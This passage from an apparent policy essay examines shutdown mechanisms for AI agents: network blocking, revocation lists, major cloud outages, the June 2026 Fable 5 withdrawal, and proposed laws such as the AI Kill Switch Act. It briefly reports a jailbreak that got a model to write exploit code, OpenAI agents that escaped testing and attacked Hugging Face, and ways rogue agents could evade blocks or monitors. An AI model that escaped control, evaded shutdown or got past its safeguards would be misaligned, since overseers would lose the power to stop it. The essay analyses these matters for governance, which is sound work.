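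Russia also uses the same equipment for repression. Since September 2025, Russians can be fined for deliberately searching for content that the state calls extremist. A law that Vladimir Putin signed in February 2026 lets the Federal Security Service order providers to cut off internet and phone connections without a court order, on grounds that the president will define. Human Rights Watch argues that any restriction should have a lawful basis and a legitimate purpose, and should be the least intrusive way to achieve that purpose.

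Democracies block networks too. Zhang and Sastry describe how a Brazilian court blocked the social network X after the company declined to appoint a legal representative. About 21 million people lost access, and more than 2.5 million users moved to its competitor Bluesky within days. Zhang and Sastry allow that a government may have valid reasons for censorship, such as keeping the peace. But the filtering equipment works equally well whether or not the reasons are valid.

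### Blocking agents instead of people

Filters would have trouble telling a harmful agent's traffic from other traffic. MCP and A2A, two of the main agent protocols, run over the same web technology as an ordinary browser. A rule like China's, which exempts traffic that begins like TLS, would let an agent's encrypted messages through. A peer-to-peer network that used its own form of full encryption would be easier to spot. Timing and volume might reveal that a program rather than a person was using a connection, but harmless agents would probably show similar patterns.

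Blocking a known address or name is simpler, but it could repeat the mistakes of Russia's 2018 attempt to block Telegram. Amazon hosts many MCP services, so blocking large ranges of its addresses to stop a few agents would disconnect many legitimate ones. Probing might be more precise. The fraudulent bakery has to answer strangers to sell to them, so investigators could find its server by placing an order. But agents that work only with one another could ignore anyone without a recognized key, much as newer proxies ignore probes.

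The evidence from Russia may also overstate how well blocking would work against agents, because much of the drop in Telegram use came from inconvenience. A person who has to find a new proxy every few minutes may give up and install Max. An agent could keep a list of proxies, test them and switch automatically, so a three-minute block would only delay it. The proxies would probably also be cheap, judging by subscription prices in China.

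When people are part of the activity, a block can still deter them by being inconvenient to bypass. If customers had to set up a VPN to order from the fraudulent bakery, most would buy their cake elsewhere. But if John's agent handled the connection for him, he might never notice the block.

Slowing connections might work better against agents that need to move a lot of data. Copying a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 13 days at 10 megabits per second. The same limit would barely affect agents that exchange short messages, so they could keep coordinating an attack.

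A national block does not shut down an agent running in another country, so it would be most useful for keeping the agent from reaching domestic targets such as hospitals. Hospitals can do much of this themselves by accepting connections only from approved machines. This is practical for medical equipment because only a few known suppliers need outside access to it, but a country that filtered all its traffic this way would cut off most of the internet.

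## Outages and compromise of central shutdown systems

A network of agents might have one central service that keeps a revocation list, which every agent must check before it pays anyone. While the service works, adding a fraudulent bakery to the list would cut it off from its customers within minutes. But the service is also a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown disrupts everything that depends on it. If agents refuse to pay when they can't check the list, an outage stops payments to honest bakeries too. If agents pay anyway, or staff can't get into the system to add the fraudulent bakery, the fraud continues and nobody can stop it.

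### When the revocation list is unreachable

Designers have to decide in advance what an agent does when the central system doesn't answer. A fail-safe design falls back to the state its designers consider safe, which for a permission check usually means refusing the action. A fail-open design lets the action go ahead. OpenAI's Control Room is fail-safe, because research models get no permission to produce output while it is down.

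The better choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the share of requests that involve a revoked agent, H the harm each of those would do, and C the cost of refusing an honest request. Refusing is better when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose that one cake order in 10,000 goes to a revoked bakery and that losing an honest order costs $5. Refusing is then worthwhile only if each fraud does at least about $50,000 of harm, so an agent that buys cakes should fail open. An agent that can move large sums or change a hospital's equipment settings could do much more harm, so it should probably refuse. Somebody must still be ready to take over when it does, because a patient may need the new setting.

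The share p is unlikely to stay constant during an outage. Fraudsters who hear that the list is down have good reason to act quickly, and they might cause the outage themselves by flooding the service with traffic, which doesn't require stealing anything. Such an attack lets a revoked agent keep operating if agents fail open, and it stops all agents if they fail safe.

A middle option is to let agents use a saved copy of the revocation list until it expires. If agents refresh their copies every hour and each copy is valid for 24 hours, they can keep working through a 12-hour outage. But an agent that defenders need to revoke during that time could keep trading with anyone who relies on a saved copy. If copies expired after five minutes, the agent could do this only briefly, but a ten-minute outage would stop all agents.

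### Four outages at three companies

CrowdStrike, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cloudflare have published detailed accounts of recent outages. Each outage began in a central system that a very large number of machines depended on, though none was an attack or involved a revocation list for agents.

| Outage | What went wrong | Time to correct the fault | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty detection file crashed Windows computers | 78 minutes | Almost 11 days, for about 99% of machines |
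| AWS, October 2025 | A database lost its internet address | 2 hours 37 minutes | About 14.5 hours for most services |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | An oversized file crashed traffic software | 3 hours 10 minutes | 5 hours 46 minutes |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | A kill switch triggered an old bug | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

CrowdStrike's security software runs partly in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, the company released a file describing new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the file required the software to check a 21st value, but the software supplied only 20. The software read past the end of the list in memory, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because the test files allowed any value in the 21st position.

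CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages, but not its detection files. The Hacker News (2024) reported that a crash caused by one of these files crippled millions of Windows devices. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. Computers that had already crashed often couldn't download a correction, so people had to repair them by hand at first, and automated repair began only on July 22. A mistaken halt of agents could be just as slow to reverse if it cut off the connection they needed to receive permission to restart.

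The AWS outage began late on October 19, 2025, in northern Virginia, with a database called DynamoDB that many other Amazon services use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes three copies of a program that kept the database's address up to date. One copy was running slowly and overwrote the newest settings with old ones. Another then deleted those old settings because they were out of date, which left the database with no address. The automation could not repair this, so engineers fixed it manually.

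Restoring the address did not end the outage. The system that manages rented machines had such a large backlog that it could not catch up, and engineers had no established procedure for this. New machines did not start normally again until the following afternoon. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

This outage combined both forms of failure. Many services stopped, but rented machines already running stayed up, as would any harmful agent on them. AWS' management system lost contact with the physical servers and could not process changes to the machines on them until it reconnected. For about an hour and a half, many customers also had trouble signing in to the control panel, including some trying to reach other regions. During that time, an owner might have been unable to shut down an agent through AWS.

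Customers couldn't open support requests either, although AWS had planned for that kind of failure. Its support centre moved to another region as intended, and would have bypassed the account-checking subsystem if it had received no response. But the subsystem returned invalid responses, and the support centre locked out legitimate customers. An agent that checks a revocation list likewise needs a rule for wrong responses as well as for no response. A cryptographic signature would let the agent reject a garbled list, but would not help if the service signed an incorrect one.

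Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for a large number of websites. On November 18, 2025, a change to a database's permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognize bots. The larger file exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that carries traffic, so visitors saw error pages (Cloudflare, 2025). The database produced a new file every five minutes, and at first only some of them were bad, so the network kept recovering and failing. Staff suspected an attack and worried that it came from Aisuru, one of the botnets that police disrupted four months later.

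Most customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on another Cloudflare product that was down. An older version of the software, which some customers used, didn't crash but gave every visitor the lowest possible score, so websites that blocked suspected bots also blocked people. A revocation service that wrongly listed every agent would have a similar effect.

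After this outage, Cloudflare planned to add more global kill switches for individual features. On December 5, one of its existing kill switches caused another outage. Cloudflare had followed its standard procedure to turn off an internal testing tool, and the order reached its whole network within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025). The kill switch correctly skipped the rule that ran the tool, but another part of the program still tried to use the rule's missing results and failed. Cloudflare had never used the kill switch on that type of rule. The failure affected customers who accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic.

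An outage at a model provider would stop agents much as the US order against Anthropic's two models did in June 2026. Owning part of the infrastructure doesn't always protect against outages. In Cloudflare's outage of February 20, 2026, some customers who had brought their own internet addresses lost their connections because Cloudflare withdrew the routes to those addresses.

Outages can also weaken controls after service returns. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies affected by the November outage, including whether staff had moved work to unapproved services and whether temporary workarounds had become permanent. If a revocation service went down often, people might configure their agents to ignore it, and some would forget to change the setting back.

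### Stealing the power to stop agents

A shutdown system sends commands that other machines must carry out, which makes it attractive to attackers. An attacker who steals the key used to sign those commands can halt every agent on the network, perhaps for ransom. They can also keep a harmful agent running by removing it from the revocation list, or by locking out the staff who would add it. An insider with a valid key could do the same.

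Criminals did something similar in July 2021 with VSA, a program that the software company Kaseya sold to IT firms for managing their clients' computers remotely. They exploited flaws in VSA, switched off some of Windows' built-in protection, and then used the program to send ransomware disguised as an update. They broke into the servers of fewer than 60 Kaseya customers but through them reached as many as 1,500 businesses. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop had to close hundreds of shops because its tills stopped working. The attackers did not need Kaseya's signing keys because the managed computers already accepted commands from the servers.

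Kaseya responded by shutting down its own hosted service and telling customers to switch off their VSA servers. This limited the attack but left IT firms without their usual way of managing the computers they looked after. Defenders of an agent network would face the same problem if they had to turn off a compromised shutdown system while harmful agents were active.

The theft of signing power can also make it impossible to revoke only the fraudulent credentials. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to verify websites, and created more than 500 fraudulent ones. Someone used a false certificate for Google to spy on users, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar's records were incomplete, so nobody could be sure of finding every fraudulent certificate. Browser makers stopped trusting any DigiNotar certificate, including the genuine ones on Dutch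 government websites.

If someone stole an agent network's shutdown key, members would have to reject all orders signed with it, including genuine ones. Until they accepted a new key, there would be no trustworthy way to order a halt. Dividing the key among several holders would make it harder to steal, but the network would still need a procedure for replacing it.

An ordinary software error doesn't necessarily give attackers this kind of control. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* concluded that attackers could not have used the July 2024 bug to run their own code or gain extra privileges. But the outage showed how much disruption attackers could cause if they controlled CrowdStrike's update system.

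### CrowdStrike's kill switch for agents

On November 3, 2026, CrowdStrike launched a kill switch in Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring and controlling companies' AI agents. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes the company's claim that a defender can terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the company's network.

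The version available at launch was narrower. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that it blocks an agent's access to AI models at a gateway that the agent's requests pass through. CrowdStrike said it would soon be able to terminate agents on the machines where they run, but gave no date. Until then, an agent that reaches its model by another route, or has a model on its own machine, could keep working. Like any halt, the block doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Gartner analyst Apeksha Kaushik warned that its effectiveness also depends on whether anyone has compromised the security system.

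Several features would limit the damage from a mistaken activation. *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026) reports that the product can detect an agent's activity, but a person must decide whether to cut the agent off and whether to reinstate it. The agent's code stays in place, so restoring access should be much easier than repairing a crashed computer. The product also records who used the switch. If each company's administrators can stop only that company's agents, one administrator's mistake would not spread to other customers.

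Human approval still doesn't limit how many agents a person can stop at once, and a record helps only afterwards. A CrowdStrike executive described the choice as "very binary", because the defender either kills the agent or doesn't. An administrator who wrongly stopped an agent halfway through issuing refunds could leave some customers unpaid. It would help to show the administrator which agents and unfinished tasks an order would affect, and to require a second person's approval for orders affecting more than a certain number of agents.

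A fault at CrowdStrike itself could have a much wider effect. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that its software is on hundreds of millions of devices, though not all of them run agents. Since the 2024 outage, the company has released detection files in stages and let customers choose where and when to install them. These precautions would help prevent a faulty update from activating the kill switch everywhere, if CrowdStrike also applies them to the switch's software and settings.

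### How far better engineering can help

Defenders of central control can reply that these were design mistakes, and that engineers can correct them without giving up the ability to stop agents quickly. Cloudflare has done the most to test this argument. Its *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan for preventing similar outages, and the company had finished the work by May 2026.

Cloudflare's main change was to send most internal settings to a small part of the network first, rather than to the whole network at once. It now monitors the results and automatically reverses any change that causes problems. Cloudflare expects this would have caught the November file before it affected more than a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible, since an automated test detected the failure within three minutes of the first customer errors.

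Staged release is harder to use for an emergency stop, which has to spread quickly to be useful. Cloudflare says it rarely needs to change its whole network almost instantly, but stopping a fast-moving harmful agent could be one of the exceptions. Engineers can avoid much of this conflict by releasing the kill switch's software in stages and rehearsing each type of stop beforehand, so that only the order itself has to spread quickly. A rehearsal on a few servers would probably have exposed the years-old bug that caused the December outage.

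Cloudflare also changed its software to keep using the last working version of a setting when a new one is unreadable. If no working version exists, each product either lets traffic through or blocks it, depending on which would do less harm. The same approach would protect agents from a corrupted revocation list, but not from a readable list that wrongly included every bakery.

Narrower scopes are a better safeguard against that mistake. Cloudflare has begun dividing its services into independent copies for different groups of customers. AWS is limiting how much capacity one automated safety check can remove, after such checks repeatedly took healthy machines out of service during its outage. An agent network could likewise require further approval for any order to stop more than, say, 100 agents. But stopping the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents involved in the July 2026 attack would then have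 required either about 12 separate orders or a wait for approval.

Redundancy helps when a machine or building fails, but less when every copy has the same flaw. To make its system more resilient, AWS already had three independent copies of the program that updated its database's address. An unlikely interaction between two of them caused the outage.

Cloudflare created backup access to 18 important services in case its staff are locked out in an emergency, and more than 200 people practised using it on April 7, 2026. Previously, only a handful of people had emergency access, and it gave them few tools. The change addresses the delays of 2025, when Cloudflare's own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, but it also gives attackers more routes to try and more accounts to steal.

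Monitoring might reveal some attacks. If a thief ordered every agent on a network to stop, traffic would fall suddenly and the system could reverse the order. A thief who blocked a necessary stop would be harder to notice, because honest agents would keep working and measures of the network's health would look normal. Defenders could check for this by regularly revoking a harmless test agent and seeing whether other agents still deal with it.

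## Who may order a shutdown, and how the power can be abused

Suppose a platform lists both the fraudulent bakery and an honest one, and also sells cakes through its own agent. It can use the same command to delist the fraudulent bakery or its honest competitor, because the software checks only that the order comes from an authorized account. A power to halt agents can therefore do harm even if the software works and nobody steals access to it.

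The concentration argument against central control is that anyone who can stop harmful agents can also stop competitors, critics or the people of another country. If only a few companies have this power, a government that wants to misuse it only has to pressure those few. The companies may not even have to use the power, because a seller who could lose every customer overnight has good reason not to criticize the platform. Some people conclude that the power is safest if nobody holds it.

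### Rivals and critics

Platforms have favoured their own services before. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own price-comparison service prominently in search results while demoting rival services. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. A platform could similarly rank rivals' agents low or delay their messages, which would be harder to prove than a ban.

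A platform can also have both safety and commercial reasons for blocking an agent. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shopped on Amazon's site for users. Amazon said the agent posed as an ordinary browser and put customers' data at risk. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted shoppers to see its advertisements. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, so both companies could be right.

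In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar distinguish agents that a platform controls from "agent advocates", which the user controls. They expect platform agents to deepen surveillance, make it harder for users to leave and strengthen already dominant companies. For example, a platform's agent might steer a customer to the bakery that pays the platform the highest commission, while the customer's own agent could look for the best cake. They recommend public access to computing and capable models that no platform owns, open standards for interoperability and safety, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

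None of this requires a network without operators. John could control his own agent and still find bakeries through a platform, as long as he could take the agent elsewhere. The case for agent advocates therefore supports letting users leave more strongly than it supports removing every means of halting an agent.

Suppliers can cut off a critic without a court order, as happened to WikiLeaks. It began publishing secret US diplomatic cables on November 28, 2010. Three days later, Amazon stopped hosting its website after staff of Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, had asked the company about it. WikiLeaks then lost its domain name service, and PayPal, Mastercard and Visa stopped handling its donations. Amazon denied acting because of the government and said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service.

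WikiLeaks soon found other hosts and domain names, but said the loss of payment services cost it 95 percent of its income. In 2011, it began accepting bitcoin, which no company could block. Iceland's Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that Visa's local partner had to resume processing the donations, more than two years after it had stopped. Defenders would use the same chokepoints of hosting, domain names and payments against the fraudulent bakery. Some people thought WikiLeaks was endangering lives and deserved to lose its suppliers, but nobody had to prove this before the suppliers acted.

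### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 is the clearest test of these worries in AI. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers that diverted risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations for defensive cybersecurity.

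Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable.

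At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone within hours.

Anthropic set out its objections the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood that the jailbreak essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models could do the same, and that nobody had told it of a jailbreak that led to harm. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases of frontier models. It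 accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent, fair process set out in statute.

The public saw the letter only when Bloomberg published it on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country. It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything, because people who use Fable 5 send a prompt and receive an answer but never receive the model.

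A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the order on this point. Export controls had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American servers, and Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the government's argument that export controls have long covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model has both civilian and military uses, like much of what they already cover.

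On June 26, the government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### Two readings of the June order

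Supporters of central control can point out that a single letter took a model offline within hours. The government also reversed the order in less than three weeks, after Anthropic fixed the specific problem.

However, there is little evidence that the halt prevented any harm. Anthropic tested other models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could reproduce the exploit from Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but if the result is right, an attacker could have switched to a model the order didn't cover. The government could reply that it had to act before it knew how far the jailbreak could go.

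Critics of central control can point to how the government used its power. It cut off people because of their nationality, gave them no hearing and did not publish its evidence. CEPA, a policy institute that works on US-European relations, argues that the order hurt people defending computer systems and angered Europeans. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government can now switch off an American company's model whenever someone reports a vulnerability.

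The order also showed signs of favouritism. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found the Pentagon's attempt to blacklist the company was probably unlawful retaliation for its speech. That finding doesn't prove that the Commerce Department had the same motive. Anthropic was also not the only company under pressure. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, although this was a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received.

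A reliable check of users' nationality would have spared American users in June. It would also have made it easier for the government to cut off foreigners without angering American customers. Better identification makes a halt more precise, which lowers the political risk of using it against a group with no vote.

### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes stopping AI sound like an engineering problem, when much of the difficulty is legal. He asks four questions about any power to stop a system: what someone can technically stop, who may order a stop, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts.

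In June, it was clear that Anthropic could cut off access to both models, but the company and the government disagreed about who should decide and how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify a shutdown. Perez saw the dispute as mainly about whose knowledge should count. Amazon's researchers, Anthropic's engineers and government officials all had relevant knowledge, and no rule determined whose assessment would prevail.

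Giving many people the power to stop something protects against one person's refusal, but it doesn't ensure that any of them will act. Perez describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell on an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone present was allowed to press the marked stop button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without doing so, and he died ten days later. Letting anyone press the button also means that one person can stop the escalator without good reason and injure other riders.

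Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers who want kill switches have left it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. This is a fair description of the June order, but it fits some of the laws and bills that follow better than others.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In October, Perez listed it among proposals that had not become law. In November, Feldgoise and colleagues linked to it as a proposal, along with a Senate bill and another House bill on the same subject.

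The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) specifies most clearly who may order a shutdown. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, and could require a company to stop a model from producing output, suspend particular users or shut the system down. The company would also have to preserve the model and its records, which would help investigators establish what happened.

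The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

- The AI system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It entered a "loss-of-control scenario", which means that it pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

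The second trigger is fairly easy to check, but the fourth is very broad. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes it as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the bill's definition doesn't require risk. An agent that tries to get John a discount he didn't ask for might qualify. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown there, but the Secretary would be the first to judge what is proportionate.

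The bill might also not cover the incident that drew attention to it. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was testing its agents when they escaped. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the exclusion may have ended once the agents broke out, but it doesn't define "other structured testing". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that one of the models involved was unreleased, which may also put it outside the bill, because the bill applies to technology that a company makes available to others.

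A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could therefore wait up to a week for a decision from the same official who issued the order. It could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling.

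The penalties would make it expensive for a company to disobey an order and contest it later. Fines could reach $20 million a day. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be nearly 15 times what the smallest covered company earns from it in a day.

The June order would probably not have met any of the bill's four triggers, since Amazon's researchers had persuaded the model to help them and nobody reported any harm. But the bill wouldn't have prevented the order, because it leaves export controls as they are, and a government could use them again if it found the new law too demanding.

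An opinion article in CyberScoop opposes the bill for a different reason. It argues that the proposed kill switch would create new weaknesses for attackers to exploit, and compares it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device for which the US government would have held copies of the decryption keys. The comparison is imperfect, since a power to stop a model need not let anyone read its users' messages. The article recommends mandatory adversarial testing, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules instead. These could prevent some incidents, but they wouldn't settle who may stop a system after an incident has begun.

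### California, Europe and South Korea

California has so far only asked for advice on how to shut down AI models. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and every derivative under their control, while considering whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the order does not yet require a shutoff. *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026) reports that state agencies had until November 16 to recommend shutdown mechanisms and ways of placing independent inspectors inside AI companies.

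Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar way to halt them in a safe state. The provider must build it in, and the people overseeing the system can use it. Perez points out that no public authority can order them to press it, and that the Act doesn't define a safe state. The EU has postponed these requirements along with the Act's other rules for high-risk systems. Under another article, the European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

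South Korea has the most direct emergency power of the four. Since 2020, Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has allowed the head of any central government agency to require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. Perez doubts this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across the central government and no institution is responsible for preparing to use it. The law also lets the science minister recommend, but not require, that companies build in a shutdown function. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how such a shutdown would work.

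| Power | Who can order a stop | Trigger | Does it reach software that no company operates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | No |
| California's executive order | Nobody yet | None yet | Undecided |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (postponed) | The people overseeing the system | Their own judgement | Only if someone is overseeing it |
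| South Korea's Article 60 (in force) | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Possibly, through the user |

### Software that no company operates

The AI Kill Switch Act applies only to companies that offer a covered system to others, for example as a hosted service. It exempts anyone who uses or provides AI solely for personal, academic or non-commercial purposes. The fraudulent bakery is commercial, but the Act would not cover it because its revenue is far below $500 million. The Secretary could change these definitions each year and would have to consider how developers make their models' weights available. The changes could extend the Act to more companies that host open-weight models, but an order to one of them would not affect a copy of a model on the bakery's own computer.

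South Korea's law could apply more broadly because it covers users as well as developers and providers. An agency could order the bakery's owner to shut the agent down, if it could identify the owner and the owner was within its reach. If the owner had sealed the agent in hardware and given up the keys, the owner could only try to find the machine and unplug it.

Only seven of the forty documents in Perez's survey of AI rules contained a binding requirement to stop or be able to stop. None of those in force covered the servers an agent runs on, the chips or the power supply. He proposes requiring that the ability to stop an agent be maintained at each site where this is possible, and giving public authorities emergency powers over infrastructure. These measures would reach many agents that the American bill would miss, because an agent without an operator still runs on a machine.

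Extending shutdown powers beyond AI companies to cloud companies would also concentrate more power in the officials who hold them. An official who can order a cloud company to stop any program has power over newspapers, opposition parties and foreign businesses that use its servers. The further a shutdown power extends beyond AI companies, the more it resembles the control over internet providers that Russia has used against Telegram.

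### Legal limits on the power to stop

Defenders of central control can reply that democracies already let officials arrest people and close dangerous factories, and use law to limit abuse of these powers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took this view shortly before the June order, in an essay that Rozenshtein cites. He wanted the government to be able to block models that independent assessors had found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

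Narrow triggers make it harder to invent a reason for a shutdown. A threshold such as ten deaths is hard to dispute, but officials could not order a shutdown until ten people had died. One compromise is to let officials take mild measures on weaker evidence and require strong evidence for a full shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act partly takes this approach. The Secretary would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down or disable one of its abilities when there was credible evidence of a risk.

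A court can review an urgent halt afterwards without delaying it. If emergency orders expired after 72 hours unless a judge extended them, the government could still have acted against Fable 5 on Friday evening, but it would have had to present its evidence by Monday evening. The AI Kill Switch Act has no such time limit, so an order could remain in place until the Secretary withdrew it or a court overturned it. With a time limit, however, a judge may not understand the technical evidence in three days, and a dangerous agent could resume if the order expired before the court ruled. Independent evaluators could help the judge, and Perez wants them to have an enforceable right to see the evidence.

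Published reasons would help outsiders judge whether officials treat similar companies alike. Full publication could be dangerous, because other people can use a jailbreak once they have read a description of it. The government could instead publish the order's legal basis, its scope and the type of danger, and show the details to the court in private. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress, but it doesn't require publication or set a deadline. Only the affected company could challenge an order through the Act's review process, so a foreign hospital that lost access to its model would have to rely on the company to object.

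Compensation could help the hospital and make officials more careful, since their department would have to pay for unjustified shutdowns. It might also make them too cautious in a real emergency. To reduce this problem, compensation could come from a central fund and depend on whether the order was reasonable given what officials knew, not on whether the danger turned out to be real. Money would be a poor remedy for a critic silenced the week before an election. None of the four measures described here offers compensation for unjustified shutdowns, as far as Perez's survey and the bill's text show.

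The rules for restarting matter as much as the rules for stopping, because a company that is losing revenue may agree to almost anything. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its restrictions after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to future models, a share of its computing for research, and staff for joint projects. Anthropic described these promises as building on nearly two years of cooperation. They may be sensible, but they go well beyond fixing one jailbreak. A fairer rule would require the original order to state the conditions for restarting and limit them to addressing the danger that justified the halt.

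Limits on government orders don't stop a company from misusing its own power. Amazon dropped WikiLeaks without a government order, and a platform could drop the honest bakery the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act partly addresses this by requiring online platforms to give reasons when they suspend a user and, except for small companies, to offer a way to complain. A similar rule for agent platforms could let the bakery challenge its removal, though it might lose its customers while it waited.

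All these safeguards depend on independent courts and a government that obeys them. They do little for people whose security services can order a shutdown without a judge's approval, or for foreigners whom another country's courts don't protect. For them, an agent that no one else can switch off may be the only reliable safeguard, though the same design would also protect the fraudulent bakery.

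## Emergency stops without a single owner

A network could try to have an emergency stop that no single company or official controls. It could leave the decision to an automatic rule, divide it among several people, or let each member decide whether to keep dealing with a suspect agent. The table compares four designs.

| Design | Trigger | Who acts | Speed | Who can ignore it | How activity resumes |
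|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | A measured quantity crosses a set limit | Software | Seconds or less | Anyone whose activity doesn't pass through that software | A timer runs out, or someone finishes checking the cause |
| Threshold stop | Enough key holders agree that there is an emergency | A set number of independent holders, k out of n | Minutes to days | Anyone whose software doesn't check for the order | The holders or a wider vote lift it, or it expires |
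| Shared revocation list | A publisher adds an agent's key | Each member that uses the list | Minutes to hours, depending on how often members update | Members that don't use the list | The publisher removes the key, or members drop the list |
| Local refusal | One member distrusts an agent | That member | At once, for that member | Everyone else | The member relents |

### Circuit breakers on stock exchanges

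US stock exchanges publish the exact limits that trigger their circuit breakers. If the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, all trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20 percent limit applies. Individual stocks have narrower limits. If a stock's price stays at the edge of its permitted range for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

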